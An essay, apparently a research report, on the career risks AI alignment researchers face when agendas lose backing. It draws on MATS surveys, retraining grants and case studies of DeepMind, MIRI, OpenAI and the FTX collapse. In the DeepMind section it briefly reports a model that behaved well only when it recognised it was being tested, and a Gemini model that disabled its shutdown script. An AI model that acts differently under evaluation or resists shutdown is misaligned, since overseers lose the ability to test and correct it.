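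Doctoral students tend to have the longest guaranteed funding, often three years or more, but it can tie them to a particular line of work. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* mentions university funding that restricts what students research or requires them to teach. If their agenda fails, they can usually change topic with their supervisor's agreement, and the degree has some value to employers outside alignment.

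Fellows and independent grantees therefore bear most of the loss themselves when an agenda fails near the end of their funding.

### Where MATS alumni end up

Most of the available figures on what happens to these researchers come from surveys of MATS alumni. The last column of the table shows what each figure would be if none of the people who didn't reply had that result, and then if all of them did.

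| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Result among those who replied | Possible result for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alumni of the first four programmes, early to mid-2024 | 72 | 46% | 78% doing alignment research | 36% to 90% |
| Fellows from the spring 2024 extension, December 2024 | 18 | 50% | 17% without a paid position | 8% to 58% |
| Alumni of all programmes, third quarter of 2025 | 123 | Not stated | Conflicting figures | Unknown |

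In the first survey, MATS found that 49% of respondents were working or interning in alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently, so more than a third of those still in the field had no employer. One respondent, who had been applying for AI safety jobs for years, had tried living on short grants and found it too stressful. Another thought they would probably have become a better engineer by staying in their previous job, where the technical problems were harder. If so, even a short fellowship can slightly weaken a person's fallback.

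The same survey found that 30% of alumni would have taken part for no stipend at all. That may reflect their commitment, their savings or both. People who can't afford to go without pay may never apply, so the alumni probably cope with insecurity better than the people it keeps out.

The second survey followed 36 fellows whose extension had ended in July 2024. Five months later, MATS found that 3 of the 18 it reached had no paid position. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 4% and 41%. Another six were doing independent research, and most of the fellows who considered that path had worried about its stability. MATS called the unemployment a partial failure of its own arrangements for people leaving the programme. It blamed a lack of backup plans, the difficulty of moving from supervised research to industry, and gaps in some fellows' skills. It proposed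 career coaching, preparation for job applications and earlier attention to people at risk. These could help someone find a job sooner, but they wouldn't provide an income in the meantime.

*MATS fellow selection* (2026) reports the results of the third survey. It names no author or publisher but draws on MATS's internal records of applications and mentor evaluations. MATS counted 446 fellows a few months after the survey, so if it asked them all, a little over a quarter replied.

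The analysis's page on alumni puts 50% to more than 80% of respondents at AI safety organisations, depending on their cohort, but a table on the same page gives 83% to 100%. The table also lists all 18 respondents from the most recent cohort at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI, and 17 of them at AI safety organisations. Someone on a company's safety team might reasonably count as both, but it is hard to believe that almost all of them do. A year earlier, MATS had found no clear case of an extension fellow who planned to join a frontier lab and succeeded. Until the table is corrected, it is safer not to rely on it.

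Alumni who are doing well have more reason to answer a survey from the programme that helped them, so the 2026 analysis treats its results as an upper bound. MATS also advertises that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, though another MATS announcement limits this figure to people who finished before 2025. In 2024, MATS said that because its survey was incomplete, it was looking up where every former fellow worked. If the 80% comes from that search, non-response should distort it much less.

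Even a complete count of who remains in AI safety would miss much of what a specialist can lose. Someone who gave up a failed specialism and started again as a junior on another agenda would count as a success. None of the three surveys reports outcomes by specialism, so they can't show whether people in fading agendas fare worse. The 2026 analysis groups research streams under headings such as interpretability and control when it examines admissions, but it breaks down alumni outcomes only by cohort. Anyone with access to the records could probably apply the same headings to jobs. The result could matter to many people, because MATS found that 52% of presentations in its winter 2023–24 programme featured interpretability.

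### What employers look for

A displaced specialist also needs someone to hire them. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Many organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise new staff, even when they had money to hire. They therefore preferred people who could work independently from the start, and they relied heavily on references from trusted colleagues, more than on credentials, interviews or publications.

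A specialist with years of experience who has to move to a new agenda can probably plan their own research, which a new graduate often can't. But they may still need close supervision while they learn the new agenda's methods, and their best references will come from people who worked on the old one. A retraining grant would pay for their time but might not get them an hour a week with a busy senior researcher.

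The interviews also suggest that some skills could lose value across many agendas at once. Employers mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments within an established agenda. Such people can probably move between experimental agendas fairly easily. But the organisations expected AI systems to take over much of that work, reducing demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations thought people who could create new lines of research would become more valuable within two years. Being adaptable may therefore give a junior researcher good protection against the failure of one agenda but rather little against automation that affects them all.

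Teichman presents the findings as impressions from interviews. MATS chose the organisations, and it runs the kind of fellowship the interviewees found useful for judging candidates. When a reader asked how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up, the reply was that MATS hadn't formally checked. The interviewees were employers and funders, who see the people they hire or reject but may never hear from a specialist who has given up applying.

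### Grants for people changing careers

Funders have paid for career changes into AI safety since at least 2018. In June of that year, MIRI received $150,000 for a retraining project, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which recommended the grant, said the project was for programmers and other technically skilled people considering a move into AI safety. MIRI would give them stipends, structure and guidance for three to six months.

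The programme started very small. The MIRI researcher who ran it reported on a forum that three people had received grants, all of whom he had met while recruiting. Two had finished and had taught themselves to reproduce published machine learning results. One found a job in AI safety and the other in data science.

Coefficient Giving now runs a much broader programme, covering graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and periods of exploration. It accepts applications from people who already work on reducing catastrophic risks, so a displaced alignment specialist could apply. But its nine examples of suitable applicants are all preparing for a first job in this work or moving into it from another field, and none has lost a job because an AI safety agenda failed. One example is a physicist who wants to learn interpretability.

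The four past recipients it describes came from software engineering, a biology start-up, chemical engineering and constitutional law. One of them, Bryce Cai, had planned to spend his grant on introductory projects in subjects such as interpretability, but an organisation working on biosecurity offered him an internship. Coefficient Giving let him change his plans, and he now works full-time at the biosecurity organisation. A displaced specialist would need the same freedom to change plans during a grant.

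In May 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would assess applications jointly with BlueDot for several weeks but would still make the final decisions on its own programme. BlueDot's career transition grants are also mainly for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity. A displaced specialist might need to fill a skills gap, which these grants can fund, but BlueDot wants evidence that applicants are already making progress towards the new work. BlueDot has awarded 84 of these grants, worth $5.3 million, or about $63,000 each. According to BlueDot's *Grants*, it has also made 1,359 smaller awards worth $4.3 million, averaging about $3,200 each. An award of that size might fund some time on a side project but wouldn't replace a specialist's salary for long.

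These programmes could help a specialist soon after a loss. BlueDot usually decides within about two weeks, and Coefficient Giving aims for six. But they give a researcher little reason to specialise, because nobody promises a grant in advance. A researcher choosing an agenda today has to guess whether the programme will still exist in four years and whether its reviewers will like their plan. A forum commenter advised people not to quit a job on the promise of one year's funding from Open Philanthropy, and this advice is even more relevant to someone who has only a chance of being funded.

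### A few people decide where much of the money goes

Many alignment researchers depend on Coefficient Giving for funding, directly or through an employer. Its technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year with money from Good Ventures, its main funding partner. The second figure covers much more than technical research, so the two can't be used to measure growth in technical funding, and neither gives Coefficient Giving's share of the field's total funding. But one of its staff acknowledged that money from other sources is scarcer, and that some groups it thinks well of have funding gaps because they are trying to find additional funders.

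Besides making its own grants, it advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give. It says that philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but are waiting on a very small number of advisers before spending most of it. If so, new donors may add a lot of money but few independent opinions about which agendas deserve funding.

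Funding decisions draw on some independent opinions. In the discussion below Coefficient Giving's announcement, a commenter who sometimes assesses grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund said the fund brings in temporary grantmakers, who investigate for a month or two and then distribute millions of dollars. MATS receives money from that fund and Longview Philanthropy as well as Coefficient Giving.

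Concentrated funding makes separate risks more likely to hit researchers at the same time. If Coefficient Giving lost confidence in an agenda, it might stop funding the organisation that employs the specialists, while other donors followed its advice and MATS found fewer mentors in the area. The displaced researchers might then apply to Coefficient Giving for money to retrain. It could well treat them generously, because it can doubt an agenda without doubting the people who worked on it, but they would have few alternatives if it didn't.

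A specialist can also lose support without anyone deciding that their agenda has failed. Coefficient Giving said that some organisations were waiting for grants to be renewed or enlarged because it had nobody free to assess them. It had also closed a call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time identifying gaps and finding people to start new projects. This may well be a better use of their time, but it removed one way for researchers with existing agendas to apply.

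### What retraining does for displaced workers

Nobody appears to have published a controlled evaluation of any of these grants. Cai estimated that his move into AI safety would have taken several months longer without a grant, but four successful recipients can't show the average effect of these grants. Economists have studied retraining for other displaced workers much more closely.

Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme that began in 1974, pays for retraining and extends unemployment benefits for people who lose their jobs to imports or offshoring. The first large evaluation of recent decades, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), compared participants with similar people who claimed ordinary unemployment benefits, and found mostly negative results. However, the participants had lost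 their jobs in 2005 and 2006, and many finished two or three years of training just as a severe recession hit, while the comparison group had been able to look for work earlier. People who chose to retrain may also have differed from those who didn't in ways the records couldn't show.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reduced this second problem. Government investigators decide whether trade caused a group of layoffs, and some are more lenient than others. Because cases reached investigators more or less at random, otherwise similar workers had different chances of approval. Hyman used these differences to estimate the programme's effect on about 300,000 workers over 20 years.

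Workers who retrained gave up roughly $10,000 of income while they studied, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than comparable workers who hadn't. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and most of the rest from working more. In areas with high unemployment, workers who received help were about 28 percentage points more likely to change industry and 20 points more likely to move to another local labour market. A 2022 version of *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* reports the same main results.

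The programme was expensive, though, at about $10,000 a year for each person's training and $15,000 a year for their extended benefits, typically for two years. Hyman estimated an annual return of between 0% and 9.1%, which he considered a lower bound, partly because some eligible workers never took up the help.

The annual gain had also disappeared by the tenth year. Hyman attributed this to the new skills going out of date too, since the advantage faded only in states where training was short. The same could happen in alignment, where grants for three to six months are common and methods change faster than in most trades. Researchers may need less training because they start with more general knowledge, but those who retrain for whichever agenda is currently popular could be displaced again a few years later. Training in skills that several agendas share might protect them for longer.

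*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) reviews 207 studies of programmes for unemployed people, and about half of the estimates in those studies concern training. On average, training raised the share of participants in work by 2.0 percentage points within a year of finishing, 6.6 points after one to two years, and 6.7 points after that. The early effect is small partly because people stop looking for jobs while they train. Programmes that mainly helped people search for jobs had steadier but smaller effects, between one and two points.

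A funder who checked on retrained researchers only when their grants ended would therefore probably underestimate the benefit. Even MATS's follow-up after five months may be too early. Card and colleagues also found that programmes tended to help more when people had been out of work for a long time, and during recessions. By analogy, a retraining grant might help most when an agenda has collapsed and similar jobs are hard to find, though no one has tested this with researchers.

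Most of these studies compared people who received help with people who didn't, so their results don't show whether the first group took jobs that the second would otherwise have got. This would be a serious problem in alignment if there were few posts and many applicants, because a grant might then help one displaced specialist by pushing another out of the field. A grant would do more good where organisations have posts they can't fill, or if it also helped pay for supervision so that organisations could take on more people.

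Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recommends combining compensation with help to adjust, and gives commitment and speed as two of its principles. Existing alignment grants are fairly quick, but they commit funders to very little in advance. Trade Adjustment Assistance has clearer rules, and its investigators ask why a whole group lost their jobs, whereas alignment funders judge each applicant's plans. A retraining fund could likewise cover everyone working on an agenda once the agenda's main backers withdrew, so specialists would know in advance what they could count on. It might also encourage employers to close struggling teams sooner, because someone else would pay for their staff to retrain. Hyman raised a similar concern about firms that learn their workers are eligible for help, but thought the effect was unlikely to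 outweigh the other reasons his estimates might be too low.

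## Case reports: agendas dropped by their backers

Employers have already closed or redirected alignment teams without a retraining fund to share the cost. In 2024 and 2025, MIRI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publicly moved away from work they had heavily promoted. All three organisations are prominent and their staff often write about their work, whereas most researchers change direction without announcing it. These cases therefore can't show how often specialists lose their posts, or what usually happens to a little-known researcher on a one-year grant.

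### Google DeepMind steps back from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, into recognisable features. It learns to rebuild each list from a large set of features, using only a few at a time.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on the method, at first mainly trying to rebuild the lists more accurately from fewer features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, team leader Nanda (2025) said he hadn't learned much in the first half of that year, because better scores didn't show whether the method was useful.

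The team then compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity directly, on the practical task of detecting requests with harmful intent. Both learned from about 4,000 examples. The harder test used 3,850 others, including unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply) and harmless requests that looked harmful. The team expected classifiers built on a few recognisable features to handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better, because they would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

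The opposite happened. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the linear probe scored above 0.99 even on the harder test. Classifiers that used a single feature did worse. Those that used five or more were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of request but lost more accuracy than the probe did on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chat conversations helped, but not enough. The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the team had used them to find and remove misleading patterns in the data, which also helped the probe.

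In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. It suspected that interpretability researchers had invested too much in the method, though it didn't call it useless. The team made a wider change in December, when it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up its goal of almost completely reverse-engineering models. It would instead work on safety problems where it could check its progress on current models.

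The announcement describes a team changing its work and doesn't mention anyone losing a job. Google had paid the team for a year to build expertise that was now worth less, and it kept paying them while they found something else to work on.

Google DeepMind claims that interpretability researchers' skills "transfer well" to other important problems. Its main example comes from Anthropic, where a new model had appeared to behave perfectly in safety tests because it could tell it was being tested. Interpretability researchers there altered the model's internal activity to weaken this awareness, and the rate of bad behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. They did this by comparing the model's activity on a single pair of prompts, a method that worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders.

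In another example, the DeepMind team investigated why a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and clarified the prompt. After that, the model always complied. The investigation needed careful experiments but no knowledge of the model's internals.

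These examples suggest that general skills stayed more useful than knowledge of the method. Someone who knows how to work with a model's internal activity, or how to rule out a false explanation, can use that on the next problem, while someone whose advantage was training sparse autoencoders efficiently has lost more. The claim also comes from people with secure jobs, access to advanced models and colleagues who were changing direction at the same time, so they had less to lose from a slow start than a student looking for a first job.

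### People outside the company who had built on the method

The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said that this branch of interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Many of them did not work for Google. In its December announcement, the team urged them to consider a similar change and argued that its approach would also suit people outside large companies, partly because simple methods need less computing power. But outsiders can't do some of the team's new work, such as studying records of how Google trained Gemini 3, which Nanda mentioned.

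No public survey seems to have followed the students and grantees who had built on sparse autoencoders, but people still work on the method. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers do so, and it lists DeepMind's negative results among the criticisms of the method. In *Can SAEs capture neural geometry?*, Goodfire, an interpretability company, has continued to study what the features represent.

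Outsiders who wanted to stay could therefore find colleagues, and perhaps an employer. The headcount doesn't show whether it became harder for them to publish or renew a grant after one of the best-known teams lost interest. A student halfway through a doctorate might keep the same stipend and supervisor but have fewer potential employers at the end.

### Has the method failed?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the tests hadn't settled how useful sparse autoencoders were. He argued that even a perfect one might not produce classifiers that handled unfamiliar requests better. In his view, the team had tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on only a few concepts. He was glad it had done the experiments, but he thought the results were better evidence about the limits of interpretability in that setting than about sparse autoencoders.

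The team replied that the decision had never rested on one test. Several other practical uses had also disappointed, researchers kept finding defects such as missing features, and most of the successes were in rather narrow or artificial settings. The team argued that if the method were as good as people had hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". Its members also admitted that they disagreed about how much weight this test deserved.

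Marks accepted much of this, and agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's thinking had good reason to change their minds. But he had always treated sparse autoencoders as a rough way of grouping a model's activity, so for him they had lost much less of their value. People who agreed about most of the evidence could still disagree about whether the method had failed, because they had wanted different things from it.

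Later work hasn't settled the argument. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known true features and found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. This is strong evidence against treating the features an autoencoder finds as a faithful list of a model's concepts, if the artificial data resemble a real model closely enough.

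In *Position*, a paper presented in 2026, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders may be poor at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. Nanda had drawn a similar distinction in December. This distinction would explain why sparse autoencoders were outperformed at detecting harmful intent, a concept the researchers had chosen in advance.

Even the negative results on known concepts are disputed. *AxBench* claimed in its subtitle that even simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at steering language models, and a reply claimed in its title that sparse autoencoders can beat simple methods. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) presents a rap song about the dispute, with a verse for each side. In the blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga argues for continuing the research despite the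 disappointment.

An insurer would struggle to say when the loss occurred. It could choose the unproductive months of early 2024, the tests of March 2025, the change of direction in December 2025 or the artificial-data results of February 2026, or it could conclude that there had been no loss yet. Suppose a researcher had bought cover in January 2025 and claimed in April. This would be an ordinary claim if the loss dates from March, but if it dates from 2024, the researcher bought cover after the loss had begun and may have known about it.

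### MIRI parts with its agent foundations team

MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013. Krakovna noted in 2017 that no other group shared MIRI's combination of assumptions. No similar employer was therefore likely to take over the work if MIRI stopped paying for it.

MIRI (2023) gave the first public warning when it announced that technical research was no longer its top priority, though it would continue to support several programmes. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt the most advanced AI development. Its main work would now be public communication and policy.

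In mid-June, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, increasingly doubted that such work would yield significant results soon enough. A change in how much time they expected to have was enough to end the jobs, even though nobody had shown that the mathematics was wrong.

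MIRI considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it become an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with money donors had set aside for it. MIRI decided a complete separation made more sense, while praising some of the team's work as "stellar".

When MIRI posted the announcement on a forum, one reader asked how the researchers were "going to eat". A MIRI employee replied that the leadership wasn't hopeful enough about agent foundations to keep paying for it, though he thought it was good for the world that the research existed. Another reader had been trying to find the team a new home. At first he opposed the split, but he came to think the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, where they could raise their own money and choose their own direction.

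That organisation was slow to appear. The reader later reported that AFFINE, a new network for agent foundations, had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but had received relatively little money. It still looked as if the researchers would have to apply for funding separately.

That August, one of them, Abram Demski, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured any funding. He had spent much of his research time that year first on MIRI's decision about the team, then on job and grant applications. He had set up a page where readers could support him with monthly payments, though he didn't expect it to become his main income. One reader urged him to add a $10,000-a-month option, arguing that nobody can choose an amount that isn't offered.

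Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski to continue roughly the same research. He planned to do so, studying when an AI system that can modify itself would preserve the properties that make it safe. He therefore needed funding to keep using the skills he already had. A typical retraining grant would have been little use to him unless he was willing to change agenda.

Demski also wanted to work more openly, partly because secret research at MIRI had left him feeling burned out. Secrecy may add to a specialist's losses, since it is hard to show a new funder work that a former employer asked to keep private. A well-known backer's departure can also discourage others from similar work. One researcher who still considers this kind of work essential has argued that when MIRI gave up, many people concluded that anything similar was doomed.

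These accounts cover the team only up to the period after the split, so they can't show whether its members had found stable incomes by 2026.

### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within days of each other. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

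OpenAI described the dissolution more positively, saying it was integrating the group more deeply across its research (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit*, 2024). Leike said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety.

Kahn interviewed about six people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to the promised 20%. One said nobody had told the team how OpenAI would calculate the figure, or whether most of it might arrive only in the fourth year. Several thought Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue for more. All of Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to him, but Leike's public statements support their general account.

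The team had published results in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and it doesn't seem to have ended because of a scientific failure. After Leike left, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, said the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theories about future ones. Researchers who had run experiments on large models presumably had the skills for this testing. None of the statements explains where the 25 went or how much of their old work they could continue.

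The two leaders had the easiest time staying in their specialism, and they had options that few members of a disbanded team would have. Leike joined Anthropic that month to work on similar problems, and Sutskever co-founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, in June.

A researcher who disliked their reassignment also had a financial reason to stay quiet. OpenAI's exit terms let it take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they criticised the company, and staff had heard that they would also lose the shares if they refused to sign the terms. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing it. Still, Kahn's sources cited fear of losing their shares or jobs as a reason for anonymity. A researcher might stay in a poorly matched role at the company rather than risk several years of earnings.

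The team had also encouraged outsiders to work on its agenda. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced $10 million in grants, funded jointly with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Laboratories, non-profits and individuals could receive $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could receive $150,000 for one year, half of it as a stipend. OpenAI particularly wanted people who had never worked on alignment before. By the time a student finished the year, the team most likely to understand their work, and perhaps hire them, no longer existed. There seems to be no public account of how the grantees fared.

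Later reorganisations make it harder to treat reassignment as lasting protection. In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded another group, which had studied whether the company and the world were ready for very capable AI. According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, other teams absorbed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which it calls Superalignment's successor, in February 2026 after 16 months. A specialist who moved to each new safety team in turn could have kept a salary throughout and still had to start again more than once in two years.

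### Why some people kept their jobs

Google and OpenAI are large enough to have other work for an experienced AI researcher. MIRI is a small non-profit, and its new priority was persuading the public and policymakers, which is very different work from proving theorems. But size is only part of the explanation, because MIRI still supported some technical research and had considered giving the team a new focus. As the team's employer, it could also see how hard the team worked better than distant funders could. MIRI admired the team's results, but it didn't value the other work the team could do enough to keep the team.

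Advance warning seems to have mattered less than having other work to move to. The MIRI researchers had the longest warning, with a public change of priorities the year before and months of internal discussion, but Demski still spent more than a month without a job or a grant. The remaining Superalignment staff seem to have had almost no warning, but they kept their salaries. At DeepMind, the researchers led the change, so they could start new projects before ending the old ones.

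The three groups also differed widely in how far they moved from their old subjects, so the average pivot penalty is a poor guide to any of them. The DeepMind team stayed close to its old subject. The Superalignment staff may have moved a little or a lot, depending on where OpenAI placed them. Demski lost his employer but didn't change his research.

Job security can also make the field less diverse. OpenAI kept paying the remaining staff but broke up the team that pursued their agenda. At MIRI the researchers lost their incomes, but the agenda survived because people such as Demski kept working on it. A field that relied only on reassignment might keep its researchers employed but move them all to whatever work large employers currently preferred. Google DeepMind recognised part of this risk when it said that ambitious reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several, even though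 it no longer wanted to pursue that work itself.

### What should trigger a payment?

An insurance fund for specialists would need a rule for when it pays, and three possible rules lead to very different results in these cases.

| The fund pays when... | DeepMind's team | Outside researchers on sparse autoencoders | MIRI's team | Reassigned OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence shows that the agenda has failed | Disputed | Disputed | No | No |
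| A major backer withdraws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| The researcher loses a post or grant | No | Only those who lost one | Yes | No |

The first rule would have paid nothing to the MIRI researchers, who needed the money most, even though it sounds the most natural. It would also turn scientific disagreements into disputes about money. Experts like Marks and the DeepMind team would have to decide whether a method had failed while hundreds of their colleagues waited for compensation, and some of the experts might have claims of their own.

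The second rule would pay people who had lost no income. Payouts would also depend on how an organisation described its decision, since OpenAI could say it had integrated its team rather than abandoned the work.

The third rule is the easiest to check and would have covered Demski. On its own, though, it would also cover people who lost a job for reasons unrelated to their specialism. A fund could limit this by paying only those who lost their income within two years of a major backer's public withdrawal. A doctoral student with a secure stipend would get nothing at first, but could claim if they had no post when the stipend ended.

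Such a fund should probably not require claimants to change agenda. Demski's advisers thought he would do more good by staying where he was, and that requirement would have pushed him out of work that few others were doing. But if the fund kept paying people to stay, it would become the agenda's new backer. A fixed limit of perhaps a year would give a specialist time to find another funder or learn something new, without requiring the insurer to judge which was wiser.

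## Case reports: shocks that hit many specialisms at once

A year of support gives a specialist time to find another funder only if other funders still have money. In November 2022, researchers across AI safety lost a major funder within days, while the obvious replacement was cutting back.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, provided most of the money for the Future Fund, which launched in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. Howcroft (2023) reports in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June. On 11 November, FTX filed for bankruptcy after what American prosecutors called an "epic" fraud. The fund's staff resigned the same day and warned that the fund probably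 wouldn't honour its commitments.

Korbinian Kettnaker had just started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, relying on a $158,000 Future Fund grant that hadn't yet arrived. His college gave him until the end of January to find other funding. He couldn't, so he asked to put his place on hold and left on 1 February, though nothing had happened to make his subject less promising.

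Researchers who had already received their grants could have to repay salary they had already spent. Under American bankruptcy law, a court can order the return (or "clawback") of payments that a company made in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy. In February 2023, FTX asked people who had received its money to return it by the end of the month, and said it might sue those who didn't.

Organisations seem to have repaid most of what FTX recovered. *FTX examiner report* quotes the bankruptcy examiner's findings that FTX collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, and that its lawyers decided the smallest donations weren't worth pursuing. Even so, many people with grants below $50,000 had received letters asking for money. The charity Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* that it had paid back $26.8 million,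 equal to everything it received from FTX in 2022. BERI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, also returned all its FTX money.

Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* describes a claim against Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the AI Alignment Forum. Lightcone disputed the amount and said it had spent almost all its FTX grants before the collapse. Researchers in every agenda use the forum, so a claim against one organisation could have affected people who had never taken FTX money. The deadline for court action has since passed. Most recipients should now be safe, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, though one reader warned that courts outside the United States might still hear claims.

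### Emergency help from a weakened funder

Open Philanthropy was the natural place to turn. It had no money in FTX, but it now had more applicants and less to give them. Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets had lost almost half their value during 2022. In November, it paused most new commitments in AI risk and related areas for about a month while it decided how much to raise its standards. It kept its existing promises and still expected to spend billions of dollars over the coming decades.

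Open Philanthropy also invited the Future Fund's grantees to apply for help. It promised to consider the benefits of stability but otherwise judged them like any other applicants, and it warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. It eventually recommended $753,162 for individuals' career transitions, on top of its grants to affected organisations. Nonlinear, a much smaller organisation, offered less than $10,000 per person through a form that took under ten minutes. The money came from its staff and other donors.

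A commenter on the pause argued that the field had as many good people and ideas as before and only money had become scarce, so each extra dollar should have done an unusual amount of good. If that is right, a reserve would have been most valuable just when the main funder had to be more selective.

Another reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would guarantee grantees against clawbacks. Its staff didn't expect to, and a third reader explained that a guarantee could attract lawsuits, because few people would sue a philosophy student with no savings but many more would if they knew an insurer would pay. The same reader thought an insurer might also help people who felt morally obliged to return money, by matching whatever they repaid from their own pockets. That would discourage them from being generous entirely at the insurer's expense.

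The grantees worked on different agendas, but they shared a funder, faced the same legal threat and had few other funders to turn to. Most presumably needed income rather than retraining while they looked for a new funder, as Demski did after he left MIRI. Some still had to change career because the remaining funders couldn't support everyone.

### What language models did to language researchers

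OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The release left many natural language processing researchers without a problem to solve, though they still had salaries and grants.

Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers about this period. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said many of the problems his colleagues were working on disappeared in a day. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, said researchers expect a rival to overtake a particular project now and then, but ChatGPT overtook whole types of research. Christopher Potts of Stanford had specialised in sentiment classification (judging whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative emotion). He said questions like this used to be central and had become peripheral.

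The change had begun years earlier. In 2018, researchers dropped many projects when Google released the language model BERT. In 2020, Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried OpenAI's GPT-3 on his recent students' dissertation topics. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken one student five years.

Experts found it hard to tell which developments mattered. When Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, McCoy's research team dismissed it as a fad. Potts expected to expose GPT-3 as a party trick but had to admit to his group that he couldn't. An insurer relying on these researchers' estimates of the risk to their specialisms would probably have charged far too little.

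Doctoral students who had already begun their dissertations had to change direction sharply. Some formed support groups. Liam Dugan, then a student, knew nobody who quit, but he saw people become cynical and put in less effort. Stipends kept the students employed, but they lost some of the research that was supposed to get them their first job. Callison-Burch said tenure helped. Senior academics could lose the subject they cared about without losing their income, and some gained influence, as he did when Congress invited him to testify.

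Industry researchers had less choice. Nazneen Rajani worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon after ChatGPT's release, her manager told her that the company had fired some of the research team and that she should choose between two kinds of model training if she wanted to stay. She then helped reproduce ChatGPT as open-source software, and that work later helped her raise money for her own company.

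Others adapted by finding problems the new models hadn't solved. Kalika Bali, at Microsoft Research India, became interested in adapting models to local culture, because translating a maths problem about key lime pie into Hindi doesn't help someone who has never heard of the dish. Beltagy's institute had enough computing power to build an open language model of its own. Julian Michael moved into alignment. Julie Kallini, who started her doctorate in 2023, learned the fundamentals of machine learning thoroughly instead of specialising only in trends that might not last.

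These researchers worked on different topics, but they all assumed that computers would stay bad at language for some time. They also all came to need expensive computing. However, the technology that made their specialisms obsolete also brought a lot of money and attention to related work, so many of them could move to something better funded. Alignment researchers can't count on having that option. The interviews may also make adapting look easier than it was, since they don't include the people Hugging Face fired.

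### Ten alignment problems and one automated researcher

Automation could do something similar to alignment researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on ten problems that many people in the field work on.

| Alignment failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
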